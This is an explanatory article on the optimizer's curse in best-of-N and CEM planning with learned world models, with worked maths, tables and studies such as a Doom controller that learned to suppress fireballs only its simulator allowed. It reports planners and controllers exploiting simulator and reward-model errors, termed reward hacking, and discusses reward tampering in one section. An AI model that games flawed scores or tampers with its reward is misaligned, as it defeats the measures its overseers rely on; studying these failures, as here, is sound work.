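# The optimizer's curse in best-of-N selection over imagined outcomes

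## How a planner chooses among imagined outcomes

Model-based planning means choosing actions by first predicting what each would lead to. A planner, the part of a robot or software agent that decides what to do next, comes up with several options, runs each through a simulator, scores the predicted results and executes the option with the top score. Control engineers have worked like this since the 1960s and 1970s, mostly with equations and simulators they built by hand, according to *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026). Newer simulators are often neural networks that learn from recordings how a room, a robot arm or a web page responds to an action. These networks are commonly called world models.

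Learned simulators make mistakes, and a planner that picks the option with the highest score tends to select options that the simulator has overestimated. A high score can result from a good option or from simulator error, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. Decision theorists call this effect the optimizer's curse. The highest of many noisy estimates will, on average, exceed the true value of the chosen option, even if each estimate taken alone is unbiased.

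### One decision, step by step

*Cosmos Policy* (2026) describes a robot controller built on a video-generating model. In one task, a two-armed robot has to open a slider bag and put a candy inside, and a difference of a millimetre can determine whether the attempt works.

The planner proposes N candidates. Each candidate is an action or sequence of actions, here 50 motor commands that cover two seconds. For each candidate, the simulator predicts the state of the scene after the commands have run. A scorer then gives that state a predicted score, a number that here estimates how well the attempt will end. The robot executes the candidate with the highest predicted score, looks at the scene again and starts over. A candidate's true value is what it achieves when executed. The planner learns this only for the candidate it executes, so the true values of the others normally stay unknown.

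The candidates a planner compares can be subgoals, poses or symbolic states instead of raw action sequences. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists these alternatives and treats what to search over as the central design choice.

The simulator in *Cosmos Policy* leaps over the whole two seconds in one prediction. Many others imagine the future in H smaller steps, and H is the rollout length. Maes and colleagues write the calculation as a cost, which is a score with the sign flipped:

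J(s₀, A) = Σ c(sₜ, aₜ), summed from t = 0 to H − 1, where sₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ)

A is the candidate's sequence of actions, P is the simulator and c is the cost of a single step. Only s₀ comes from the world, and from s₂ on, each state is predicted from another predicted state. The planner usually executes only the first few actions of the winning candidate and then plans again from what it observes, which engineers call model predictive control.

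### Best-of-N, CEM and MPPI

In the simplest search, one-shot best-of-N, the planner draws N candidates from a fixed source, scores them all, and takes the best. The source can be a robot policy sampled with different random seeds, or a language model prompted for several possible next actions. In the software library of Maes and colleagues, the candidates are a previous plan and copies of it with random noise added.

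The cross-entropy method (CEM) repeatedly samples plans from a distribution defined by a mean plan and a spread around it. In each round, it samples N candidates, scores them, keeps the best few (the elites), and replaces the mean and spread with those of the elites. The spread shrinks as the elites become more similar. After a set number of rounds, CEM returns the mean plan.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a related method, computes the new mean from all candidates instead of only the elites. It weights each candidate in proportion to exp(−(C − Cmin)/λ), where C is the candidate's predicted cost, Cmin is the lowest cost in the batch and λ is a temperature. With λ = 1, a candidate whose cost is 2 above the lowest gets about 14% of the best candidate's weight. A λ close to zero puts nearly all the weight on the best candidate, which makes MPPI closer to best-of-N, while a very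 large λ weights all candidates almost equally.

N understates the amount of search in CEM. The planner in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) draws 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds, so it scores 9,000 rollouts to produce a single plan. Each round depends on the last because it samples where the last one scored well, so a region that the simulator overrates attracts more candidates. Tian and colleagues found searches in which the predicted cost kept falling while the true cost rose. Averaging the 30 elites limits the effect of one outlier, but it doesn't correct an error that all the elites share. The final mean is also a plan that the simulator never scored.

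Best-of-N selection can also draw on more candidates than a single round produces. The web agent in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) feeds criticisms of poor candidates back to the language model that proposed them, and the model then writes new candidates. If the loop runs out of rounds, the agent picks the top scorer among all candidates evaluated so far, so the effective N is the total across rounds.

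### What the simulator is made of

A latent world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The score is typically the distance between the last predicted state and the latent state of a goal image. These rollouts take little enough computation that CEM can run thousands of them, but a person can't spot nonsense in a list of numbers as they could in a video. H is easy to misread here because the models that Tian and colleagues tested predict one state per block of five actions. A plan has five blocks, so 25 actions take only five predictions.

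*CLAP* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a video generator takes an instruction, recent camera frames and a sequence of future actions, and outputs a sample of the frames that would follow. Something else then has to judge the frames. N stays small because this process takes so much computation. *Cosmos Policy* takes around five seconds to plan a chunk of actions, with N processors running in parallel, and the robot carries out that chunk in two seconds. Some newer systems, called world action models, use one network to propose an action and generate its imagined future together. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) samples four such pairs per decision and scores each on whether the imagined frames fit the proposed motor commands and how much task progress the last frame shows.

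When a language model is the simulator, the imagined outcome is text. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, calls the pattern propose–simulate–score. The simplest example is WebDreamer, a web-browsing agent. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it chooses the action a that maximises score(sim(o, a)), where o is the current page and a language model does both the simulating and the scoring. In *How To Train Your World Model* (2026), the language model that proposes the candidates also grades each predicted observation, in a separate call, with a whole number from 1 to 10. A scale this coarse makes ties likely, and when they occur the tie-breaking rule picks the action. Rollouts tend to be short. The web agent with the correction loop follows WebDreamer in looking one step ahead, whereas *R-WoM* (2025) describes a version where the model imagines k steps for each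 candidate.

### A controller that beat its own imagination

In the best-known demonstration of the problem, *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a level of the video game Doom where monsters throw fireballs and the player has to stay alive. They trained one network to compress the frames and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player dies. Then they trained a small controller entirely inside this learned game, using an evolutionary search to adjust its 1,088 parameters to lengthen predicted survival. This method searches over policies ahead of time rather than over actions at the moment of choice, but it selects by the same rule.

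In early runs, the controller found movements that kept the simulated monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form, certain movements put it out. The real game has no such moves. The controller also received the predicting network's hidden memory as input, which made the network easier to manipulate.

Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into each predicted frame, and tested the resulting controllers in the real game. Each score is the average number of time steps survived. An episode stops at 2,100 steps, and a player who moves at random lasts about 210.

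| Temperature | Learned game | Real game | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

At the lowest temperature the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so a near-perfect score did not measure its ability to dodge. More randomness made the learned game harder to exploit, but too much made it too hard to learn from. Scores varied widely (the standard deviation of the 1,092 average is 556), so the ordering of the last three rows is less reliable than the large gap between them and the first two.

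### Where the error in a score comes from

Survival time is an easy thing to judge. The Doom controllers failed because the learned game was wrong about monsters, and most planners have more than that to worry about. Write J for the number the judge gives an outcome, U for what an outcome is really worth, and E for an average over repeated rollouts of the same candidate. The error in one predicted score then splits exactly into three parts:

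J(imagined) − E[U(real)] = {J(imagined) − E[J(imagined)]} + {E[J(imagined)] − E[J(real)]} + {E[J(real)] − E[U(real)]}

The first source of error is random variation between rollouts, since a simulator that samples futures will sometimes produce an unusually good one by chance. *Cosmos Policy* predicts three future states for each candidate and five values for each state, fifteen values in all. The planner checks whether most of them indicate success or failure, then averages only the values in the majority. This guards against outliers, but a candidate with eight predicted successes out of fifteen can score about as well as one with fifteen.

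The second bracketed term is the error from wrong dynamics. The first version of the simulator in *Cosmos Policy* learned only from demonstrations, almost all of them successful, and it could fail to predict that the robot would lose its grip on the bag's slider. Averaging fifteen predictions does not help if all fifteen wrongly show the robot keeping its grip. Further training on recorded attempts, including failures, made the predictions more accurate.

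The last bracket measures the judge's error. A judge that gives sharp images higher scores can choose the wrong action even when the prediction is perfect. Separating this error from errors in the dynamics is harder in practice than in the algebra, because estimating the middle term, E[J(real)], requires executing the candidate and running the judge on what happened. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Beyond Visual Quality*, which tested a world action model in a simulated kitchen. They showed that the scores missed candidates that would have succeeded, but couldn't tell whether the predicted images had obscured the difference or the judges had failed to detect it. Telling these apart requires imagined and real images of the same actions at the same moment.

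### Disappointment and loss

Scoring errors can cause both disappointment and loss. Disappointment is the average amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true value. Loss is the value the planner gives up by not choosing the best candidate. Suppose candidate A is truly worth 6 and candidate B is worth 5. If a simulator scores them 9 and 8, the planner chooses A, with a disappointment of 3 and no loss. If it scores them 4 and 5, the planner chooses B, with no disappointment and a loss of 1.

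The Doom results show both patterns. At temperature 1.00, the learned game overstated survival by 277 steps, but the controller was still useful because it lasted four times as long as random play and passed the 750 steps that count as solving the task. At 0.10, the overstatement was far larger and the controller did no better than random play, so the search had not helped.

Loss can also be measured by task success alone, without looking at the size of the scores. Yuan and colleagues took 48 recorded moments in the kitchen, had the model propose 16 candidates at each, and executed every one. Choosing at random succeeded 68.9% of the time, and choosing with knowledge of the outcomes 79.2%. Choosing by the model's own learned value estimate succeeded 66.7% of the time, which recovered none of the available gain but did no clear harm. At 42 of the 48 moments, all the candidates succeeded or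 all of them failed, so inflated scores could not affect task success. Someone who only wants the robot to choose well can tolerate heavily inflated scores, but someone deciding whether to run the winning plan at all cannot, because that decision depends on the score itself.

### Why alignment researchers care

Some proposals for keeping AI systems from corrupting their own goals rely on this same loop. An agent may collect more reward by altering the mechanism that issues it than by doing its task, a problem called reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) credits Schmidhuber with one remedy, which is to have the agent judge simulated futures by its current reward function. This removes the motive to rewrite that function, because a future in which the agent has done so earns no extra credit. The argument assumes, among other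 things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and it leaves open how to specify a good reward function. The remedy also requires the simulated futures to be accurate. The paper's pseudocode takes a predictive model as an input, computes the expected reward of every possible policy and returns the policy with the highest. If the model badly overrates some policy, this exhaustive search is likely to find it, and the agent may then do something that its untampered reward function would score as a disaster.

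Anyone who runs a planner has to choose N and H and work with a simulator of limited accuracy. As N grows, does the winner's true value keep rising, level off or fall, and by how much does its predicted score exceed that value? Does a longer H add important consequences to the prediction, or mostly add simulator error? How accurate does the simulator have to be on the candidates likely to win, rather than on average ones, before more search is worth doing?

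## Calculating how far the winner's score overstates its value

The winner's score can come out too high even if the simulator is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved this in *The Optimizer's Curse* for business decisions in which analysts estimate the value of several alternatives and a manager picks the one with the highest estimate. They assume only that each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the alternative's true value when averaged over the analysts' possible errors. The result also applies to a planner that scores N candidates and picks the one with the highest score.

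### The proof

Write V(i) for the predicted score of candidate i and μ(i) for its true value. Let w be the winner, the candidate with the highest score, and let b be the candidate that is truly best. The planner knows w but not b. The short proof that Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives consists of two inequalities:

V(w) − μ(w) ≥ V(w) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The left inequality holds because no candidate has a higher true value than b, and the right one holds because no candidate has a higher score than w. The true values alone determine which candidate is b, so its score is an unbiased estimate, and the last expression averages zero over the scoring errors. The first expression, the overstatement, is never smaller than the last, so it averages zero or more. We can't assume that w's score is also unbiased, because the scoring errors help determine which candidate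 is w.

Splitting the overstatement into three pieces shows how large it is:

V(w) − μ(w) = {V(w) − V(b)} + {V(b) − μ(b)} + {μ(b) − μ(w)}

When scores are unbiased, the middle piece averages zero over many decisions. The other two pieces are the margin by which the winner outscored the truly best candidate and the loss from not choosing that candidate. The average disappointment is therefore at least as large as the average loss, and it is zero only if the best candidate always gets the top score. In a single decision, though, a planner can suffer a loss without any disappointment.

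Scoring the winner again with the same fitted model does not reveal the overstatement. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where every policy has the same value, yet using the same model to pick a policy and evaluate it still produces an estimated gain.

### How the largest error grows with N

The simplest case has N equally good candidates, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation s. The candidate with the highest score is then the one with the largest error, so the average overstatement is m × s, where m is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. There is no simple formula for m, but a computer can calculate it by numerical integration from m = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw is below x.

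| N | m | √(2 ln N) | Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.5615/N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.59 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 | 2.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.26 |

With 10 equally good candidates and an error of 5 points, the winner's score is on average 7.7 points too high. With 1,000 candidates it is 16.2 points too high, so a hundredfold increase in N roughly doubles the overstatement.

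The largest error grows slowly with N because the tail of a normal distribution thins out quickly. The chance of an error larger than x standard deviations shrinks roughly like exp(−x²/2). The largest of N errors tends to lie near the value that one draw in N exceeds, where exp(−x²/2) ≈ 1/N, and solving for x gives √(2 ln N). Each tenfold increase in N adds the same amount to x², so it adds less to x each time.

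This square root is also a strict upper limit. Nobel (2023) derives it in *Gaussian Extreme Values* by showing that the expected maximum is at most (ln N + a²s²/2)/a for every positive a. Setting a = √(2 ln N)/s gives the tightest bound, s√(2 ln N). The limit holds even if the errors aren't independent. It also holds if some candidates are better than others, because the winner's error can't exceed the largest error in the batch.

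*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) applies the same limit to a procedure that improves an AI agent by keeping the best-scoring version in each round. The score from one run over its 48 tasks has a standard deviation of 0.023. If a round compared ten versions with one run each, the winner's score would be at most 0.049 too high on average. Averaging four runs per version would halve that limit.

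However, the square root is a poor estimate of m. At N = 50, it gives 2.80 when m is 2.25. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, advise against using it unless N is enormous, and recommend the formula in the last column of the table. Any spreadsheet with an inverse normal function can compute that formula. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* provides code for exact values.

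The value of m applies only to one-shot best-of-N, so looking it up using a CEM planner's total number of rollouts gives the wrong overstatement. Its slow growth with N also depends on the errors being normal. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) lists worst cases over all error distributions. For independent errors from one distribution, the expected maximum can reach s(N − 1)/√(2N − 1), which grows roughly with the square root of N. At N = 100 this limit is 7.0s, compared with 2.51s for normal errors. Distributions that produce rare, very large errors come closest to it.

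### Three alternatives, and a corrected table

Equally good candidates are the least favourable case, because even a perfect simulator couldn't help the planner choose among them. Smith and Winkler also simulated the choice among three alternatives with different true values, −Δ, 0 and Δ, where each score had an independent normal error with standard deviation 1.

The disappointment figures they printed were wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader, Tim Nieman, noticed the error, which they traced to their simulation model. A selection of the values:

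| Separation Δ | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment fades much more slowly in the corrected table than in the original figures, where it nearly disappears once the alternatives are a couple of standard deviations apart. At a separation of 1.0, the decision-maker picks the best alternative almost three times out of four but still gets 0.54 less than the winning score. The old numbers still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's 2019 lecture notes, which reproduce the uncorrected page.

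The printed numbers appear to compare the winning score with the true value of the best alternative instead of the chosen one. At a separation of 1.0, the highest of the three scores averages about 1.22, which is 0.22 above the best alternative's true value. But the decision-maker sometimes chooses a worse alternative, so the true value of the chosen alternative averages 0.32 less than that of the best. The winning score therefore overstates the chosen alternative's value by about 0.54 on average. Anyone who measures overstatement in a planner can make the same mistake by comparing the winning score with the best available result instead of the result of the executed plan.

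### When the candidates' true values vary

A planner usually faces candidates of varying quality and doesn't know their values in advance. Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation t, and each score is the true value plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The scores then have standard deviation √(t² + s²), because the variances of independent quantities add. The highest of N scores averages m√(t² + s²).

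How much of that is real? For normal variables, the best guess of a candidate's true value is its score multiplied by the covariance of score and true value, divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is t², since the error has nothing to do with the true value, so the multiplier is t²/(t² + s²). The planner selects by looking only at the scores, so the multiplier applies to the winner as it does to any other candidate with that score. This gives

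- average true value of the winner: m·t²/√(t² + s²)
- average overstatement: m·s²/√(t² + s²)

With t = s = 1 and N = 100, the winning score averages 3.55, of which 1.77 is true value and 1.77 is overstatement (the halves don't quite add up because of rounding). The truly best of the 100 candidates is worth 2.51 on average, so the planner loses an average of 0.73 by choosing on noisy scores. With 10 candidates, the true value and the overstatement each average 1.09, and with 1,000 they each average 2.29. In this model, adding candidates always increases both the winner's average true value and the average overstatement. True value makes up the same proportion of the average winning score whatever N is. That proportion is one half here, and would be one fifth if the spread of the errors were twice the spread of the true values.

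Choosing the top scorer is also the right decision in this model, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged. But a total or average of the winners' inflated scores will also be inflated. In a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman describes a decision-maker who faces many situations, picks the better-looking of two options in each, and averages the winning estimates to value the whole strategy. Each winning estimate is too high on average, so averaging over more situations doesn't remove the excess. A planner that replans every few steps and adds up its predicted gains has the same problem.

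The winner becomes less likely to be the best candidate as N grows, even though its average true value keeps rising. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* points out that when two normal measures are imperfectly correlated, the chance that the same item ranks first on both shrinks towards zero. A planner choosing among 1,000 candidates should therefore expect to find a good plan, but not the best one.

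### Trading accuracy against N

The two formulas show how a more accurate simulator compares with a larger search. Let ρ be the correlation between scores and true values, which equals t/√(t² + s²) here. The winner's average true value is then m × ρ × t. If the correlation is halved, m must double to keep that average the same, which takes far more than twice as many candidates.

Someone building a planner may find it easier to measure how often the simulator ranks two random candidates correctly. For normal variables, this pairwise accuracy is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 75% when t = s and 50% when the scores are pure noise.

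*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares judges for AI agents that write machine-learning programs. Running one program can take hours, so an agent may use a judge to predict which of two programs will do better. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 ordered 61.5% of pairs correctly, while a smaller model trained on the results of real runs ordered 79.4% correctly. These accuracies correspond to correlations between score and true value of about 0.35 and 0.80. Choosing among 8 candidates with the better judge yields 1.42 × 0.80, or about 1.14 standard deviations of true value. Matching that with the weaker judge would require m to be 3.21 instead of 1.42, which takes 907 candidates.

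The figure of 907 comes from the normal model, and no one ran that search. It also depends on the weaker judge being as accurate on extreme candidates as on others, which a search through hundreds of programs would test.

### Errors that all candidates share

Some errors affect every candidate alike. If a robot's camera makes the goal look closer than it is, each plan may seem to end nearer to the goal by the same amount. Write each score as

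score = true value + c + e

where c is the same for all candidates in the decision and e differs from one to the next. Adding c to every score leaves the order unchanged, so the planner makes the same choice whatever c is. Only the spread of e belongs in the formulas as s. The shared error still matters for anyone who reads the score itself. If c is positive on average, its average adds to the overstatement in full. If it averages zero, it makes individual scores unreliable without making them too high in the long run.

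Smith and Winkler illustrate the calculation with two equally good alternatives whose scores are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's score overstates its value by half the fixed amount on average. If both errors always go in the same direction, the average overstatement is zero. If they always go in opposite directions, the overrated alternative always wins, and its score overstates its value by the full amount.

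Suppose the errors are normal and all candidates share a fraction r of the error variance. The remainder, (1 − r)s², then replaces s² in the formulas. With t = s = 1, N = 100 and r = 0.75, the winner's true value rises from 1.77 to 2.24 and the overstatement drops from 1.77 to 0.56. Two simulators with the same average error can therefore differ greatly as planning tools, depending on how much of that error the candidates share.

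Viakhirev and colleagues measured the effect of sharing on real selection problems. In one set, they took eight configurations of a language model, which differed in prompt and sampling temperature, and repeatedly picked the one with the highest accuracy on a small sample of test questions. With 64 questions, they either gave each configuration its own 8 or tested all eight on the same 64. They measured how far the winning score exceeded the true accuracy of the best configuration, and how far the chosen configuration's true accuracy fell below that of the best. Disappointment is the sum of the two.

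On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the excess was 18.9 percentage points and the loss was 2.5 with separate questions. With shared questions, they were 3.1 and 0.4, so disappointment fell from 21.4 points to 3.5. Across all the comparisons, the median excess was 4.9 times smaller with shared questions.

Shared luck explains only part of that reduction. In the shared design, each configuration answered eight times as many questions, which alone makes the standard error 2.8 times smaller but requires eight times as many model runs. A planner with a fixed computing budget would have to give up other runs to make these. The shared design also didn't always lead to a better choice. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the excess fell from 6.9 points to 1.1, while the loss stayed almost the same, at 0.45 with separate questions and 0.48 with shared ones.

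Planners can similarly make candidates share errors by starting all rollouts from the same state and using the same random draws for each candidate. This makes the comparison fairer when luck affects the candidates alike, but it does not correct simulator errors specific to one action.

### When some candidates have larger errors

Learned simulators rarely have the same spread of error for every candidate, as assumed so far, because they tend to predict actions like those in their training data better than unusual ones. A reader's comment on the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box is labelled 50, and that label is almost certainly right. The other nine labels can be wrong by about 20 coins in either direction, and the highest of them is 60. Each of those nine boxes actually holds 45 coins, so the box labelled 60 holds fewer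 than the reliably labelled one.

In a planner, the candidates with uncertain scores may also be worse on average. For example, a planner might score 90 familiar candidates, whose true values have mean 0, and 10 unfamiliar ones, whose true values have mean −1. The true values have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The errors in the scores are normal with mean 0, and their standard deviation is 0.3 for the familiar candidates and 3 for the unfamiliar ones.

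The earlier formulas apply to each group, with the group's mean added. For the familiar candidates, m is 2.47 and the scores have standard deviation √(1 + 0.09) = 1.04. The highest familiar score averages 2.6, and the true value of the candidate with that score averages 2.4. For the unfamiliar candidates, m is 1.54 and the scores have standard deviation √(1 + 9) = 3.16. The highest unfamiliar score averages −1 + 1.54 × 3.16, or 3.9, while the true value of the candidate with that score averages −1 + 1.54/3.16, or −0.5. The highest-scoring unfamiliar candidate therefore usually wins, even though it is worth less on average than a typical familiar one.

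Keeping the same nine-to-one mixture and changing N gives the following averages, by numerical calculation:

| N | Unfamiliar candidate wins | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value if the planner scores only the familiar ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 74% | 4.1 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 6.9 | −0.2 | 3.1 |

Increasing N now lowers the winner's true value, whereas it always raised it when the errors were equal. Between 10 and 1,000 candidates, the average winning score more than triples, while the executed plan goes from clearly better than a random familiar candidate to slightly worse. This happens because a larger search includes more large errors, nearly all of them in the scores of unfamiliar candidates. The simulator is as accurate at N = 1,000 as at N = 10, and its errors do not favour the unfamiliar group on average.

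Choosing the highest score is therefore no longer the best rule. In *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023) credit earlier work with proving this for unbiased scores with known but unequal error sizes, and with proposing to subtract a multiple of each candidate's error size before comparing. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) also lowers each score by an offset that depends only on that item's error distribution. Bayesian shrinkage pulls each score towards its group's mean, and pulls noisier scores further. In the 100-candidate example, it would reverse the order of the two leading candidates.

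More search would eventually raise the winner's true value again, since even a very noisy score contains some information, but the improvement is extremely slow. The best-scoring unfamiliar candidate is worth −1 + m/3.16 on average, so it doesn't match a randomly picked familiar candidate until m reaches 3.16, which takes more than 750 unfamiliar candidates.

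## Calculating the chance that the winner is a simulator error

When errors are normally distributed, the winner's score is too high by an amount that grows slowly with N. Learned simulators also make rarer, larger mistakes. In a learned version of Doom, for example, certain movements extinguished fireballs. How often these mistakes occur matters more than their exact size, so we calculate the probability that an outcome containing one wins.

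### False scores that always win

Suppose a fraction p of the candidates from a source get a false score, and every false score is higher than every accurate one. The winner is then erroneous if at least one candidate in the batch has a false score. A single candidate is scored accurately with probability 1 − p, and N independently drawn candidates are all scored accurately with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of an erroneous winner is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

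| N | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

When Np is well below 1, the chance that the winner is a simulator error is close to Np, so ten times as many candidates carry about ten times the risk. The chance reaches 50% at N ≈ 0.69/p, which is 693 candidates for p = 0.001. At that p, going from 10 to 1,000 candidates raises the chance from 1% to 63%, while the overstatement caused by normally distributed errors only roughly doubles.

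A planner that replans draws new candidates at every decision. With p = 0.001 and N = 100, fifty decisions use 5,000 candidates, and the chance that at least one of the fifty winners is erroneous is 99.3%. A robot running this planner will almost certainly make a bad choice, so it has to be able to recover from one.

The formula requires the value of p for the decision at hand, and using an average over many decisions can give the wrong chance. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows this for correct answers, which follow the same arithmetic. On average, the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, in 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The measured solve rates give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

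False scores can cluster in the same way. If p is 0.1 in one starting state in a hundred and 0 in the rest, it still averages 0.001. Best-of-100 then picks an erroneous winner in 1% of decisions, instead of the 9.5% expected if p were 0.001 in every state, but in the bad states it does so almost every time.

### Best-of-N multiplies any risk by at most N

However bad the scorer is, best-of-N can raise the chance of selecting a given kind of candidate by at most a factor of N. Let E be any set of candidates, such as all motions that would break the robot's gripper, and let p be the probability that one draw from the source falls in E. The winner can be in E only if at least one of the N draws is, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the N separate chances, which is Np.

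The bound holds however the planner scores the candidates, and the draws don't need to be independent as long as each has the same probability p. If a robot policy proposes a gripper-breaking motion once in a million draws, best-of-100 executes one at most once in 10,000 decisions. The bound also limits the benefit of search, since best-of-N can make an excellent plan at most N times as likely as under the source.

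For independent draws without ties, Iyengar gives the exact probability that the winner belongs to E:

P(winner in E) = N × p × E[H(Y)^(N−1)]

Y is the score of a random candidate from E, and H(y) is the chance that a random candidate from the whole source scores below y. Any of the N draws can win. Each draw falls in E with probability p, and it wins if the other N − 1 all score lower. Since H is at most 1, the chance that the winner comes from E is at most Np. It is close to Np only if candidates in E usually outscore the rest of the batch.

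### When accurate scores can still win

A false score wins only if it exceeds every accurate score in the batch, and most don't. Suppose that accurate scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a false score of exactly 3. About one accurate candidate in 740 scores higher than that. An erroneous candidate wins if the batch contains a false score and no accurate score above 3, which happens 1.0% of the time at N = 10 and 8.3% at N = 100. The risk peaks at about 20% near N = 550, drops to 16% at N = 1,000 and is almost zero at N = 10,000, because a batch that large nearly always contains an accurate score above 3. If the false score were 5, an erroneous candidate would win 99.7% of the time at N = 10,000.

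Many scorers only accept or reject, as a unit test does for a program. If the planner picks at random among the accepted candidates, its success rate levels off as N grows, at the proportion of accepted candidates that are good. Suppose 10% of candidates are good, and the scorer accepts 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Two thirds of accepted candidates are then good, so no value of N raises the success rate above two thirds.

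The proportion of accepted candidates that are good falls on hard problems. If a scorer accepts every good candidate and 1% of bad ones, about 1% of accepted candidates are bad when half of all candidates are good, and about half are bad when only 1% of all candidates are good. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this effect for language models solving mathematics problems. Human experts rechecked answers that had passed an automatic verifier and found a higher proportion of false passes on problems that had needed more attempts. A plan that passes only after many failures therefore deserves less trust than one that passes early.

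### The competition between two tails

With continuous scores, the outcome for large N depends on whether good or bad candidates produce the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses tasks where each answer is either correct or incorrect. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest score among the correct answers exceeds the highest among the incorrect ones.

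If both groups have normal scores, the highest score in a group is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N), where μ is the group's mean score and σ its standard deviation. At small N, the means matter most. As N grows, the term with σ takes over, so the group with the larger spread eventually wins even if its mean is lower. This gives four patterns, or phases:

| Higher mean score | Larger spread | Accuracy as N grows |
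|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | rises steadily towards 100% |
| correct | incorrect | rises, then falls towards 0% |
| incorrect | correct | falls, then rises towards 100% |
| incorrect | incorrect | falls steadily towards 0% |

Yano and colleagues call the second pattern reward hacking. If the two spreads are equal, the group with the higher mean wins at large N as well.

To see when the decline begins, suppose half of all answers are correct. Correct answers have scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and incorrect ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. An answer that scores 0 is correct 17% of the time. This proportion rises to 88% at a score of 3.6, then falls to 60% at a score of 6 and 3% at a score of 8. Adding candidates helps as long as it moves the winning score towards 3.6, and does harm once it pushes the score well past that. Numerical integration gives:

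| N | Chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 30 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 64% |
| 100,000 | 42% |

Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point by finding where the highest scores of the two groups meet:

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

The subscripts c and w stand for correct and wrong answers. As a guide to when to stop, n* can be far too large. In the example, n* is 2,981, but accuracy is highest between N = 20 and N = 30 and has dropped to about 72% by N = 2,981. Part of the reason is that a few wrong answers start winning long before the typical highest wrong score catches up. The authors describe n* as a crossover scale, not the exact best N, although they report that it matched the best N in their synthetic tests.

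### What the reward-model scores showed

Yano and colleagues then looked for these patterns in real scores. They used 2,878 pairs of a language model and a problem from four mathematics and programming benchmarks, with 10,000 answers per pair. Six reward models, networks trained to score answers, supplied the scores. Correct answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases. In 71%, incorrect answers also had the larger spread, so the theory predicts an eventual decline in accuracy. Only 1.4% of cases fitted the pattern in which accuracy first falls and then recovers.

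Overall accuracy nevertheless rose from 33.5% at N = 32 to 39.5% at N = 8,192 with one 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series. On the subset with identified reward hacking, accuracy stayed near 16% up to N = 512, then fell to 4.9% at N = 8,192. A larger spread among wrong answers is therefore a poor warning by itself, because accuracy may start to fall only at an N larger than anyone would use.

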